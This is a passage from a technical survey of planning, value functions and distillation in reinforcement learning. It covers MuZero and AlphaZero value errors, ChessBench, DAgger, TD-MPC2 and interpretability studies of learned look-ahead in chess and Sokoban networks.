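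He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a similar problem in MuZero's model of the environment. They trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared its predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible short sequence of actions. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the error.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated the value of each position by playing random actions in the model. They ran the search with and without the raw policy's guidance. Without that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With it, the search beat the raw policy in both control tasks when given enough simulations, but not in Breakout. In MuZero, the raw policy therefore both saves time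 and keeps the search among actions for which the model is reasonably accurate.

In the same study, full MuZero, with its value network, did much better than its raw policy throughout training on all three tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found a smaller advantage over the raw policy, perhaps because they tested fully trained agents on different tasks. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that some of those agents' raw policies may already have been optimal.

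### Wrong values behind perfect play

Researchers can check AlphaZero's value estimates only if they know the true value of each position. Grupen and colleagues therefore trained small versions of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four, which computers can solve exactly.

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the program quickly learned to play optimally. The researchers then measured the squared error of its value estimate for every legal position. This error can be as high as 4, when the network is certain of a loss and the position is a win. Most estimates were accurate, but a noticeable cluster had errors above 3.5, where the network was confident of the wrong winner. The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training. In some of these positions, the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

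The larger games have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues looked for bad estimates in endgames. They made the program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move with the lowest search probability, which led it into positions it would normally avoid. They then collected the endgame positions where the squared value error was above 1. They found 10,241 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average squared errors of 2.63 and 2.36. Because the researchers selected these positions for their large errors, the averages don't show how accurate the network is in general.

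The remedy that Grupen and colleagues propose, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program makes some of its training moves by looking one move ahead with the value network, without using the search policy. This is meant to bring the two into agreement, since the program can't know which one it will have to use next. For each position, training also adds a rotated, reflected or color-swapped copy, choosing the copy whose estimated value differs most from that of the original. In the selected positions, the results were:

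| | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, policy-value divergence | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four, value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, policy-value divergence | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The comparison of value errors is somewhat biased toward VISA-VIS, because the researchers chose these positions because AlphaZero made mistakes on them, and another network would probably make some of its mistakes elsewhere. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, they reduced this bias by using only positions where three separately trained AlphaZero networks all failed. The results for ordinary tic-tac-toe avoid it because they cover the whole game. VISA-VIS cut the average error there from 1.44 to 0.64 in poorly covered positions, and it made large errors in 0.6 percent of positions, about a seventh of AlphaZero's rate.

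### Does the divergence measure disagreement?

Grupen and colleagues measure policy-value disagreement by turning the value network into a policy. For each legal move, they take the value v of the resulting position, from the mover's point of view, and compute

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(a)) / Σ_b exp(v(b))

The divergence, KL(π, π_v), uses the search policy π, so it doesn't directly compare the network's policy and value heads. The evidence that those heads contradict each other comes mainly from individual examples.

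The formula also limits how concentrated the value-based policy can be. Values lie between −1 and 1, so a move valued as a certain win gets only e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of one valued as a certain loss. A good search policy often puts nearly all its probability on one move, and the measure counts this difference as misalignment.

Suppose a position has one winning move and eight drawn moves, and the value network scores all nine correctly. The winning move's probability under π_v is e/(e + 8), or about 25.4 percent. If the search policy puts all its probability on the winning move, the divergence is −log 0.254, or about 1.37. The policy and the values agree completely in this example, yet the divergence is close to the 1.41 that Grupen and colleagues report for 4×4 tic-tac-toe and well above the 0.975 they report for Connect Four.

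The table gives the divergence for this and three other cases in which the search policy is certain of one move.

| Legal moves | Value network's scores | Scores correct? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | all drawn | yes | 2.20 |
| 9 | chosen move wins, the rest draw | yes | 1.37 |
| 2 | chosen move wins, the other draws | yes | 0.31 |
| 2 | chosen move draws, the other wins | no, reversed | 1.31 |

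The divergence can depend more on the number of legal moves than on whether the policy and values agree. A value network that ranks two moves in the wrong order gets a lower divergence than one that ranks nine moves correctly. The reported averages therefore can't show how much real disagreement there was, though there was probably some, given the large value errors in those positions.

The softness of π_v also affects how to interpret the remedy. With one winning and eight drawn moves, a program that picks moves from π_v plays a drawn one about 75 percent of the time. Using π_v in training therefore adds a lot of near-random exploration, which could improve the value estimates simply by taking the program into more positions. The lower divergence might also partly reflect less decisive search policies, since a policy that spread its choices as π_v does would have zero divergence.

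Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe games that began from random positions. Its values were very accurate, but its divergence was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They conclude that accurate values do not guarantee agreement with the policy. Another possible explanation is that accurate values concentrated the search on fewer moves, making it less like the spread-out π_v.

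A better test would divide the values by a small temperature before computing π_v. With a temperature of 0.1, the divergence in the nine-move example falls from 1.37 to less than 0.001. Researchers could also measure how much lower the value network scores the policy's chosen move than the move it ranks highest.

The value errors were found by comparison with exact solutions, so they don't depend on this measure. Neither do the findings that the errors are concentrated in rarely visited positions and that a program can play optimally despite them.

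### Replacing the value function

Values can be inaccurate without affecting the choice of move, for example when they are all too high by the same amount. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) tests whether AlphaZero's value errors matter by replacing its value function and leaving its policy and search unchanged.

The replacement came from a simpler method, approximate value iteration (AVI), which has no policy network and no tree search. It trains a value network by looking one move ahead and using the current network's value for the best available move as the target. Boige and colleagues trained both methods on Connect Four and on a 7×7 version of Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks had the same design apart from AlphaZero's policy head, and they trained on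 the same number of positions. Measured against exact solutions, AVI's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move.

Some of this difference may arise because the two methods estimate different things. AVI estimates the value of a position under the best play. AlphaZero predicts the results of its own games, which include mistakes and deliberate exploration, so its values could be right about those games and still differ from the exact solution.

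When Boige and colleagues put AVI's values into AlphaZero's search, the program lost or drew fewer games that it should have won, and lost fewer that it should have drawn. This held in both games and at every search length they tried. AVI's values also strengthened MiniZero, an independently trained AlphaZero program, in Othello and 9×9 Go, with the search kept at 200 simulations per move. AlphaZero's value errors therefore affected its play, and search only partly made up for them.

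The experiment also shows that the value function still controls behavior in this kind of system, because replacing it changed how the program played even though the policy was not retrained. Like Marino and colleagues' swap of value estimators, however, it does not show how far the program would follow a value function that favored a different result, such as a draw.

PokaiTrainer, a program that plays competitive Pokémon battles, also depends on search, in a game where both players choose their moves at the same time, chance affects the results, and some information is hidden. As in AlphaZero, one network supplies a policy and a value, and search produces training targets. Yu (2026) reports in *PokaiTrainer* that the program won 59 percent of 150 best-of-three matches against people online. Its policy network alone lost even to a shallow search with a simple hand-written scoring rule.

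PokaiTrainer's value network also remained too optimistic early in the game. Yu says deeper searches "mask rather than fix" this problem. One likely reason is that a deeper search bases its choice on later positions, where the network's forecasts are better.

### Why the gaps persist

Most of these gaps would close, even without a consistency term in the loss, if the network could match the search policy and predict game results correctly in every position. Limited capacity is one reason it can't. An 800-simulation search can run the network hundreds of times before choosing a move, while the raw policy has to predict the outcome of that search in a single pass. The resulting shortfall, a form of amortization gap, is likely to be largest in positions that depend on an unusual sequence several moves ahead, where general patterns are a poor guide.

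The search policy that the raw policy is trained to match also changes as the raw policy improves. In the two-move example, suppose each search runs until λ = 0.1 and the network then copies the search policy perfectly. If the values stay at 0.2 and 0.6, the probability of the better move rises from 0.10 to 0.78 after the first round, 0.95 after the second and 0.99 after the third, so the gap between the two policies would soon disappear. According to the formula, the policies are equal only when every move to which the raw policy gives nonzero probability has the same search value.

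In a real game, the values of moves change as the policy improves, because a better policy leads the search to stronger replies. This can change which move is best, and the network then has to learn the new answer. The value head also lags behind, since it trains on the results of games played by both recent and older versions of the program. In board games, MuZero trains on its last million games, so its value estimates partly reflect the play of weaker, earlier versions.

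Value errors in unvisited positions are the hardest to fix with more of the same training. As the program improves, it avoids bad moves more consistently and collects less data about what follows them. Its value estimates there can stay wrong for a long time without making it lose games, because the raw policy also steers the search away from those positions. This explains how a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly while misjudging some positions, and why a breadth-first search that ignores the policy can fail so badly.

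An opponent can still force the program into unfamiliar positions. Grupen and colleagues suggest that such gaps may help explain why researchers could beat a professional-level Go program with simple strategies that amateurs can easily counter.

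## How much of a planner survives distillation into a policy?

A policy trained to copy a planner can keep much of the planner's skill, but it loses the most where the planner has to look far ahead. Whether it also keeps the planner's evaluator depends on whether it learns the planner's scores or only its choices. A network that learns the scores is itself an evaluator, but the choices alone give little information about how good the alternatives were. A copied policy can also make mistakes that lead it into situations missing from its training examples.

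### Three things a student can copy

In distillation, the planner is called the teacher and the network that copies it is called the student. For each state, the student can learn the teacher's chosen action, the teacher's value for each action, or the teacher's value for the state. At the warehouse junction, the chosen action is the corridor. The action values are 1.0 for the corridor, 0.8 for the ramp and 0 for waiting, and the state value is 1.0.

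Behavioral cloning trains the student to copy the teacher's chosen actions, which gives it a policy but no scores. Many different sets of scores would produce the same choices. For example, a teacher that scored the corridor 1.0, the ramp −5 and waiting 0.9 would also take the corridor every time. If someone closed the corridor, a teacher with the original scores would take the ramp, while one with the new scores would wait. Training data collected only with the corridor open can't distinguish the two teachers, however much of it there is.

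A student trained on action values predicts Q(s, a), and the system takes the action with the highest prediction. A student trained on state values can guide actions only if the system knows which state each action leads to. In chess the rules supply this, so AlphaZero could choose moves using its value network without a search. Either way, the system uses a copy of the evaluator whenever it acts. But, as with the maze rat's stored Q-values, changing how much one outcome is worth doesn't update the scores of the states that lead to it.

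Some students copy a search policy, which carries more information than the planner's choices but less than its values. The formula for AlphaZero's search policy, y(a) = λp(a)/(α − q(a)), rearranges to q(a) = α − λp(a)/y(a). In the earlier two-move example, this recovers the correct value difference of about 0.4 between the moves. The calculation needs λ and the raw policy p that guided the search, and a student trained only on search policies has neither.

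### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench to test how much of a chess planner a network could learn. The teacher was Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which combines search with a small value network. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion action values, each expressed as a percentage chance of winning.

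The students were transformers, the type of network behind language models. They predicted the value of each legal move, and the program played the move with the highest predicted value, without any search.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
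| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the largest student was 412 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9 percent in games between them. Doubling the student from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach, and that it was unclear whether larger models would close the gap.

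Some of the planner's strength was lost before distillation, because the teacher, Stockfish, searched each legal move separately. A position has about 30 legal moves, so these searches took roughly 1.5 seconds per position in total. Stockfish was 224 Elo points stronger when it spent the same time on a single search of the position.

One of the students' two specific weaknesses involved repetition. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the students saw only the current position and couldn't detect this. Ruoss and colleagues therefore set a move's predicted chance of winning to 50 percent if it would cause such a draw. This changes the program's choice immediately, without retraining, much as in the revaluation test. A student trained by behavioral cloning has no predicted value to correct. Even with predicted values, the correction applies only to the next move.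 The student's scores for earlier positions still ignore the risk of repetition, so an opponent can steer the program into a position where it can't avoid the draw.

The other weakness came from the training targets. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten. In winning positions, the program sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. To address this, they let Stockfish choose the move when the student's top five moves all scored above 99 percent, so the teacher played some of the winning endgames.

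### Which target transfers the most?

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three targets using students with 9 million parameters. Rank agreement measures how closely the student's ordering of all legal moves matches the teacher's, where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order.

| What the student learned | Puzzles solved | Chose the teacher's best move | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
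| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Chosen actions | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

The student trained on action values had much more data than the other two, because each position provides a value for every legal move but only one state value and one best move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained all three students on equal amounts of data, and the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the action-value student's lead.

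State values and chosen actions each provide one label per position, so comparing them is fairer. The students trained on each found the teacher's best move almost equally often, but the one trained on chosen actions had only about half the rank agreement with the teacher, so it had learned much less about how the teacher would order the other moves. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this method, behavioral cloning, may have done worse largely because it learned from a single best move rather than a full distribution over moves.

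The way a student learns a value also matters. ChessBench divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins and trains the student to predict the right one. With ordinary labels, a prediction that is off by one bin counts as just as wrong as one that is off by 50. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested a loss called HL-Gauss, which spreads each label over nearby bins. If a value falls in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about 50 percent of the label, its neighbors get 23 percent each and the next two get 2 percent each.

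Farebrother and colleagues report that the new loss narrowed the largest student's gap to Stockfish by 70 percent compared with ordinary labels. ChessBench's 95.4 percent on puzzles already includes this improvement. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests with smaller students, the loss raised the share of puzzles solved only from 80.6 to 82.0 percent.

### How strong are searchless chess networks now?

Newer students are stronger and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. The network learned to predict both the search policy and the result of the game. It was rated 2374 when it played its policy's top move and 2466 when it chose by comparing the values of the resulting positions, on a scale where ChessBench's largest student is rated 2299. Playing the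 policy's top move took about one fifty-sixth of the computation that ChessBench's largest student used per move. AlphaZero with search was rated about 2466 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, though against different opponents.

These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the ChessBench students by their games against Stockfish, the 136-million-parameter student got 2584 and the larger one got 2505. Search still adds a lot of playing strength. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1658 with its policy alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

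Tests on forced checkmates show more precisely what the student loses. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested Leela's released Chessformer network without search and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances for error, but this explains only part of the decline. If the position after the first move of a five-move mate is about as hard as a typical four-move mate, the network finds that first move about 75 percent of the time (0.580/0.772). The same calculation gives about 94 percent for three-move mates. The student therefore seems to miss many moves in a single pass when their purpose only becomes clear several moves later.

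In 71 percent of the puzzles the network failed, the correct move was its second choice, so some of what the search had found survived in the network's probabilities without affecting its play.

Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of how much of a planner a student has kept. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a large puzzle set rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points.

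### How copied policies drift

A student that learns from a planner's recorded decisions trains on the states the planner reached. When the student acts on its own, a mistake can take it to a state the planner never reached. It has no training examples there, so it is more likely to make further mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the planner in a fraction ε of the states that the planner visits. Until its first mistake, the student stays on the planner's path. The chance that it ever leaves the path is at most Tε, and in the worst case it then pays the full cost for up to T steps. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most

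Tε × T = T²ε

If ε is 0.1 percent, this limit is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200 steps. A student that can return to familiar states will usually do much better.

The bound applies only if ε is the student's error rate on new runs of the planner, not just on its training examples. This version also counts any difference from the planner as an error. That works for chess moves, but a student controlling a robot arm will almost never output exactly its planner's joint movements, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

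Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It trains the student on the states that the student itself reaches:

1. Run the student, sometimes letting the planner act in early rounds, and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the planner what it would do in each of those states.
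3. Add the answers to the data from earlier rounds, retrain the student on all of it, and repeat.

Now let ε be the rate at which the student disagrees with the planner in the states the student itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner takes over afterwards. Each step then adds at most uε to the expected cost, so T steps add at most uTε. With u = 2 and ε = 0.1 percent, this bound is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task.

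This better bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the warehouse robot can drive off a loading dock, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the task. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. The planner must also be available to label any state the student reaches, including strange ones, and the student must be able to match the planner closely across the combined data. Even then, the guarantee applies to the best student from enough rounds, which may not be the last one.

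Miłosz and colleagues point out that student networks in chess face this drift, because they learn from games played by players that search. The moves that a search visits most are also not always the best moves for a player that can't search afterwards. To address both problems, Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network on games that it played against itself without search. Unlike DAgger, which uses a planner to label the new positions, their method learned from the network's own value estimates and the results of games. The best version gained only about 17 rating points, perhaps because drift does little harm in chess or because 2,000 training steps were too few to correct it.

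### When the planner collects the data

In DAgger, the student acts and the planner labels the states it reaches. Some robot-control systems have the planner act during training while the policy learns from the resulting data. TD-MPC2, a widely used method for continuous control, works this way. It learns a model of the environment, a Q-function and a policy. To choose an action, its planner samples many short sequences of actions, some of them from the policy, and scores each one by

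r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H)

The model predicts the rewards r, and Q estimates the return after step H. The planner repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the best action sequences, then carries out the first action and plans again.

TD-MPC2 trains its policy to raise the Q-value, much as soft actor-critic does, rather than to copy this planner. The Q-function is supposed to predict the policy's returns, but nearly all of the data comes from the planner. If the Q-function overestimates an action that the policy would choose and the planner would not, the system rarely tries that action and so collects little data to correct the error.

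In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by comparing the value estimates with the policy's average return over 100 episodes run without the planner.

| Simulated task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the system's estimate was more than 20 times the policy's actual return. An ordinary actor-critic system at least tries the actions it overrates, and the results can correct the mistake.

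*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's policy with its planner. The two were about equally good at making a simple simulated walker run. On harder tasks with a humanoid and a dog, the planner performed well while the policy struggled to improve. As training went on, planning raised the estimated value of the policy's proposals by increasing amounts. Much of the system's skill on these tasks therefore stayed in the planner, and removing the planner to save time would make the system perform much worse on them.

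The value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's Q-function to score a stronger policy's actions on the dog-running task. When TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, the Q-function greatly underestimated these actions and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner had tried more of the good actions.

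Both remedies bring the policy closer to the planner. Lin and colleagues keep TD-MPC2's training but reward the policy for choosing actions that the planner was likely to take. The policy then maximizes

E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)]

where μ is the planner's recorded action distribution and β sets how closely the policy should follow it. Value estimates became more accurate on all four tasks in the table. The average return on a set of simulated humanoid tasks more than doubled, though the gain on seven other difficult tasks was small. On two tasks, Lin and colleagues also tried dropping Q from the policy's training and only imitating the planner, which worked nearly as well. The evaluator then influences the policy only through the planner's choices.

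Wang and colleagues' system, BMPC, trains its policy mainly by imitation, matching the planner's action distribution. It trains the value function on what the learned model predicts would happen if the policy acted. The policy then gives the planner better starting proposals. As the planner improves, its old decisions become outdated targets. Recomputing them all would be slow, so BMPC recomputes only a small share and stores the results. This reduced the share of training samples that needed new planning from 99 percent to 0.8 percent, with similar learning efficiency. Across 42 control tasks, BMPC learned from less data than earlier methods, with the clearest gains on complex movement tasks.

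### Copying what is possible and scoring it separately

In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) distill a planner into a policy and a value function with different roles. Their system, DISCO, teaches a robot to pack objects onto a shelf or stack them. An early placement can make later ones impossible, so the robot has to consider the whole sequence. During training, a tree search tries out placements in a simulator. The policy proposes actions for the search, and the value function estimates how likely each is to lead to success.

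Saha and colleagues train the value function on the fraction of explored continuations of each action that succeeded. They train the policy on every action in the search tree that the robot could physically carry out, even if the plan later failed. The policy therefore learns mainly which actions are possible, and the value function learns which of those are good. When the robot acts, it uses the value function to choose among the policy's proposals, without search or a simulator.

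Training the policy on all feasible actions gave a success rate of 52.8 percent (±38.9 percentage points) in later searches, compared with 32.3 percent (±24.9) for training only on actions from successful plans. This is weak evidence that the broader target is better in itself, because the reported uncertainties are large and the broader target had 8,655 training examples instead of 1,868. As with action values in ChessBench, much of the benefit may come from having more data.

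The distilled policy's success depended heavily on the quality of the planner. On 15 new shelf-packing layouts, DISCO succeeded 80.0 percent of the time. When Saha and colleagues replaced its tree search during training with each of two simpler planners and distilled those, the success rates were 6.7 and 13.3 percent.

The value function still mattered after distillation. Without it, DISCO's final policy succeeded on only 46.7 percent of the new layouts. Saha and colleagues also tested the policy from the first round of distillation with two different value functions. It succeeded on 40.0 percent of the layouts with the first-round value function and 66.7 percent with the second-round one.

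## Can a policy develop an evaluator of its own?

Training can give a policy parts of a planner that nobody designed into it. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban forms routes dozens of moves ahead and drops those that run into walls. It is harder to tell whether the network also has an evaluator, because the same numbers represent its routes and determine which one it takes. A chess network also looks ahead, but there is less evidence that it compares lines of play. Language models contain signals that predict reward, but it is not yet clear that they use these signals to choose their outputs.

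### Representing, using and scoring

Deleting a critic removes the evaluator that the designers built, but the policy may have learned another one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this possibility mesa-optimization. Training, which is itself an optimization process, produces a network that also optimizes. The network searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it, called the mesa-objective. An implicit objective, by contrast, need not be represented anywhere. The robot that heads for green floors might compare routes by how green they are, or it might just have learned to steer toward green.

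Suppose a warehouse robot with no planner is leaving the loading bay. Researchers could make three claims about its network, each stronger than the one before:

- **It represents future actions.** Its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, already reveal that it will turn left at the junction.
- **It uses them to choose.** Erasing that information changes what the robot does now.
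- **It scores alternatives.** It represents both the corridor and the ramp, rates where each one leads, and takes the better one. Changing a rating changes the choice.

A network has an evaluator only if it scores alternatives. Representing a future action is not enough, because the network may not use that representation. For example, floor markings that cause an agent to turn left may also leave a trace in its network's activations that predicts the turn.

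### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network without its search. Leela's developers had trained this network on the search results of an earlier version, so any look-ahead in it came from imitating a planner. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. Each has a best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves.

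The researchers first used probing, which means training a small separate model to predict something from a network's activations. Their probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The network therefore represents future moves, but a probe can't show whether the network uses them.

Activation patching can show whether a network uses particular information to choose its move. The researchers ran Leela on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square, at a single layer, from the altered run into the original run and let the computation continue. If this made the correct move less likely, that square held information the network needed. They picked alterations that mattered to Leela but hardly affected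 the weaker network, so that simple pattern recognition would not explain the results.

Patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, which would lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. The researchers also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles.

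So the network uses future moves to choose its current one on these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that need look-ahead, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about equally between two good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network considers both lines, but it is weak evidence that the network scores them. Move probabilities add up to 1, so weakening one move strengthens the other even if the network never compares their outcomes. Cruz also found information in the network about the fifth move and, more faintly,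 the seventh, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

### Overriding the look-ahead

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from Leela's intermediate layers directly into its output head to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final layer did not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as usual.

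Most of the abandoned moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The preference for safety probably explains many of the failures. But in a more general set of puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved, so some of the improvement may come from playing more aggressively in puzzles that favor aggressive moves.

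In 97.0 percent of the abandoned puzzles, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's final choice. The value head had an advantage, since it was given each position after the move. The training objective does not explain the failure, because the search that produces Leela's training targets put 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move when the researchers ran it. Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

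### Planning without a planner to copy

Agents trained on Sokoban are a better test of whether planning can arise by itself. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a network for this task that learns by an actor-critic method with no planner and no model of the game. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each action, keeping its internal state from one step to the next.

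The first evidence of planning was behavioral. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC solved more levels when it was given "thinking steps" at the start, in which it sees the board but its actions have no effect. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these steps raise the agent's success rate by 4.7 percent. In levels that the agent solves only with the extra steps, it tends to push the first box onto a target too early without them.

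Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself by training probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate during thinking steps. The network began to benefit from thinking steps at about the point in training when the probes began to work well.

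To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activations to represent a plan to avoid the short route and start along the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edited plan | Success, by layer edited | Success with random edits |
|---|---|---|
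| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque and colleagues edited plans in ordinary difficult levels, and the agent made the intended push 49.3 percent of the time. The rate was 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. The edits tended to fail when the push would obviously have trapped a box. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and switched to it. Both results could mean that the network evaluates plans and rejects bad ones. But the researchers edited only one square at a time, and they point out that the rest of the activations may have contradicted the edit.

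The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Its plans improved about 60 percent faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six thinking steps without a penalty eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles. The agent apparently learned to take the extra steps because a better plan makes up for the lost reward.

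### Does the Sokoban agent score its plans?

Editing a plan changes where the agent intends to go but not how good it considers the destination, so it differs from the revaluation test. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for the value scores themselves. A probe recovered the critic's output almost perfectly from the activations for the whole board, but it was probably just counting the squares that the agent planned to cross. The researchers found no separate values for competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing plans.

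A later study of the same architecture came to a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan directly from the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The network's weights build a plan from these numbers in four stages:

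1. Short path segments appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Each round of computation extends them by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it as far as the last alternative.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these numbers work like Q-values because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent follows the highest one. They therefore describe the network as a mesa-optimizer.

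The two studies differ mainly in what they count as a score. The earlier one looked for a value attached to each plan, while the later one treats the plan's strength as its value. The later interpretation is reasonable, because these strengths rank the alternatives and the ranking determines what the network does. But the strengths mostly reflect whether a clear path connects a box to a target. Neither study shows that the network can prefer one reachable outcome to another because it is worth more, which is an evaluator's main job.

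The numbers also leave out part of the reward, because a route four steps longer earns 0.4 less and the path channels don't record length. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. In ordinary levels, the network's preference for shorter routes matches the reward, but the network doesn't represent the fact that longer routes earn less.

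### Value signals in language models

Some language models have internal signals that resemble value estimates. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a model's ability to predict reward to a small set of neurons. "Value neurons" predict how well the model will do, even before it starts to answer. "Dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells associated with reward, can rate the steps of a solution as the model writes it. The paper's evidence that the value neurons are specific to reward comes from interventions on them.

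This is good evidence that the models represent something like value. The paper also uses the dopamine neurons to guide a search over possible solutions, but an outside program reads the signal and compares the solutions. The search shows that an engineer can use the neurons as an evaluator, but not that the model uses them to compare its own options when it writes an answer without the program.

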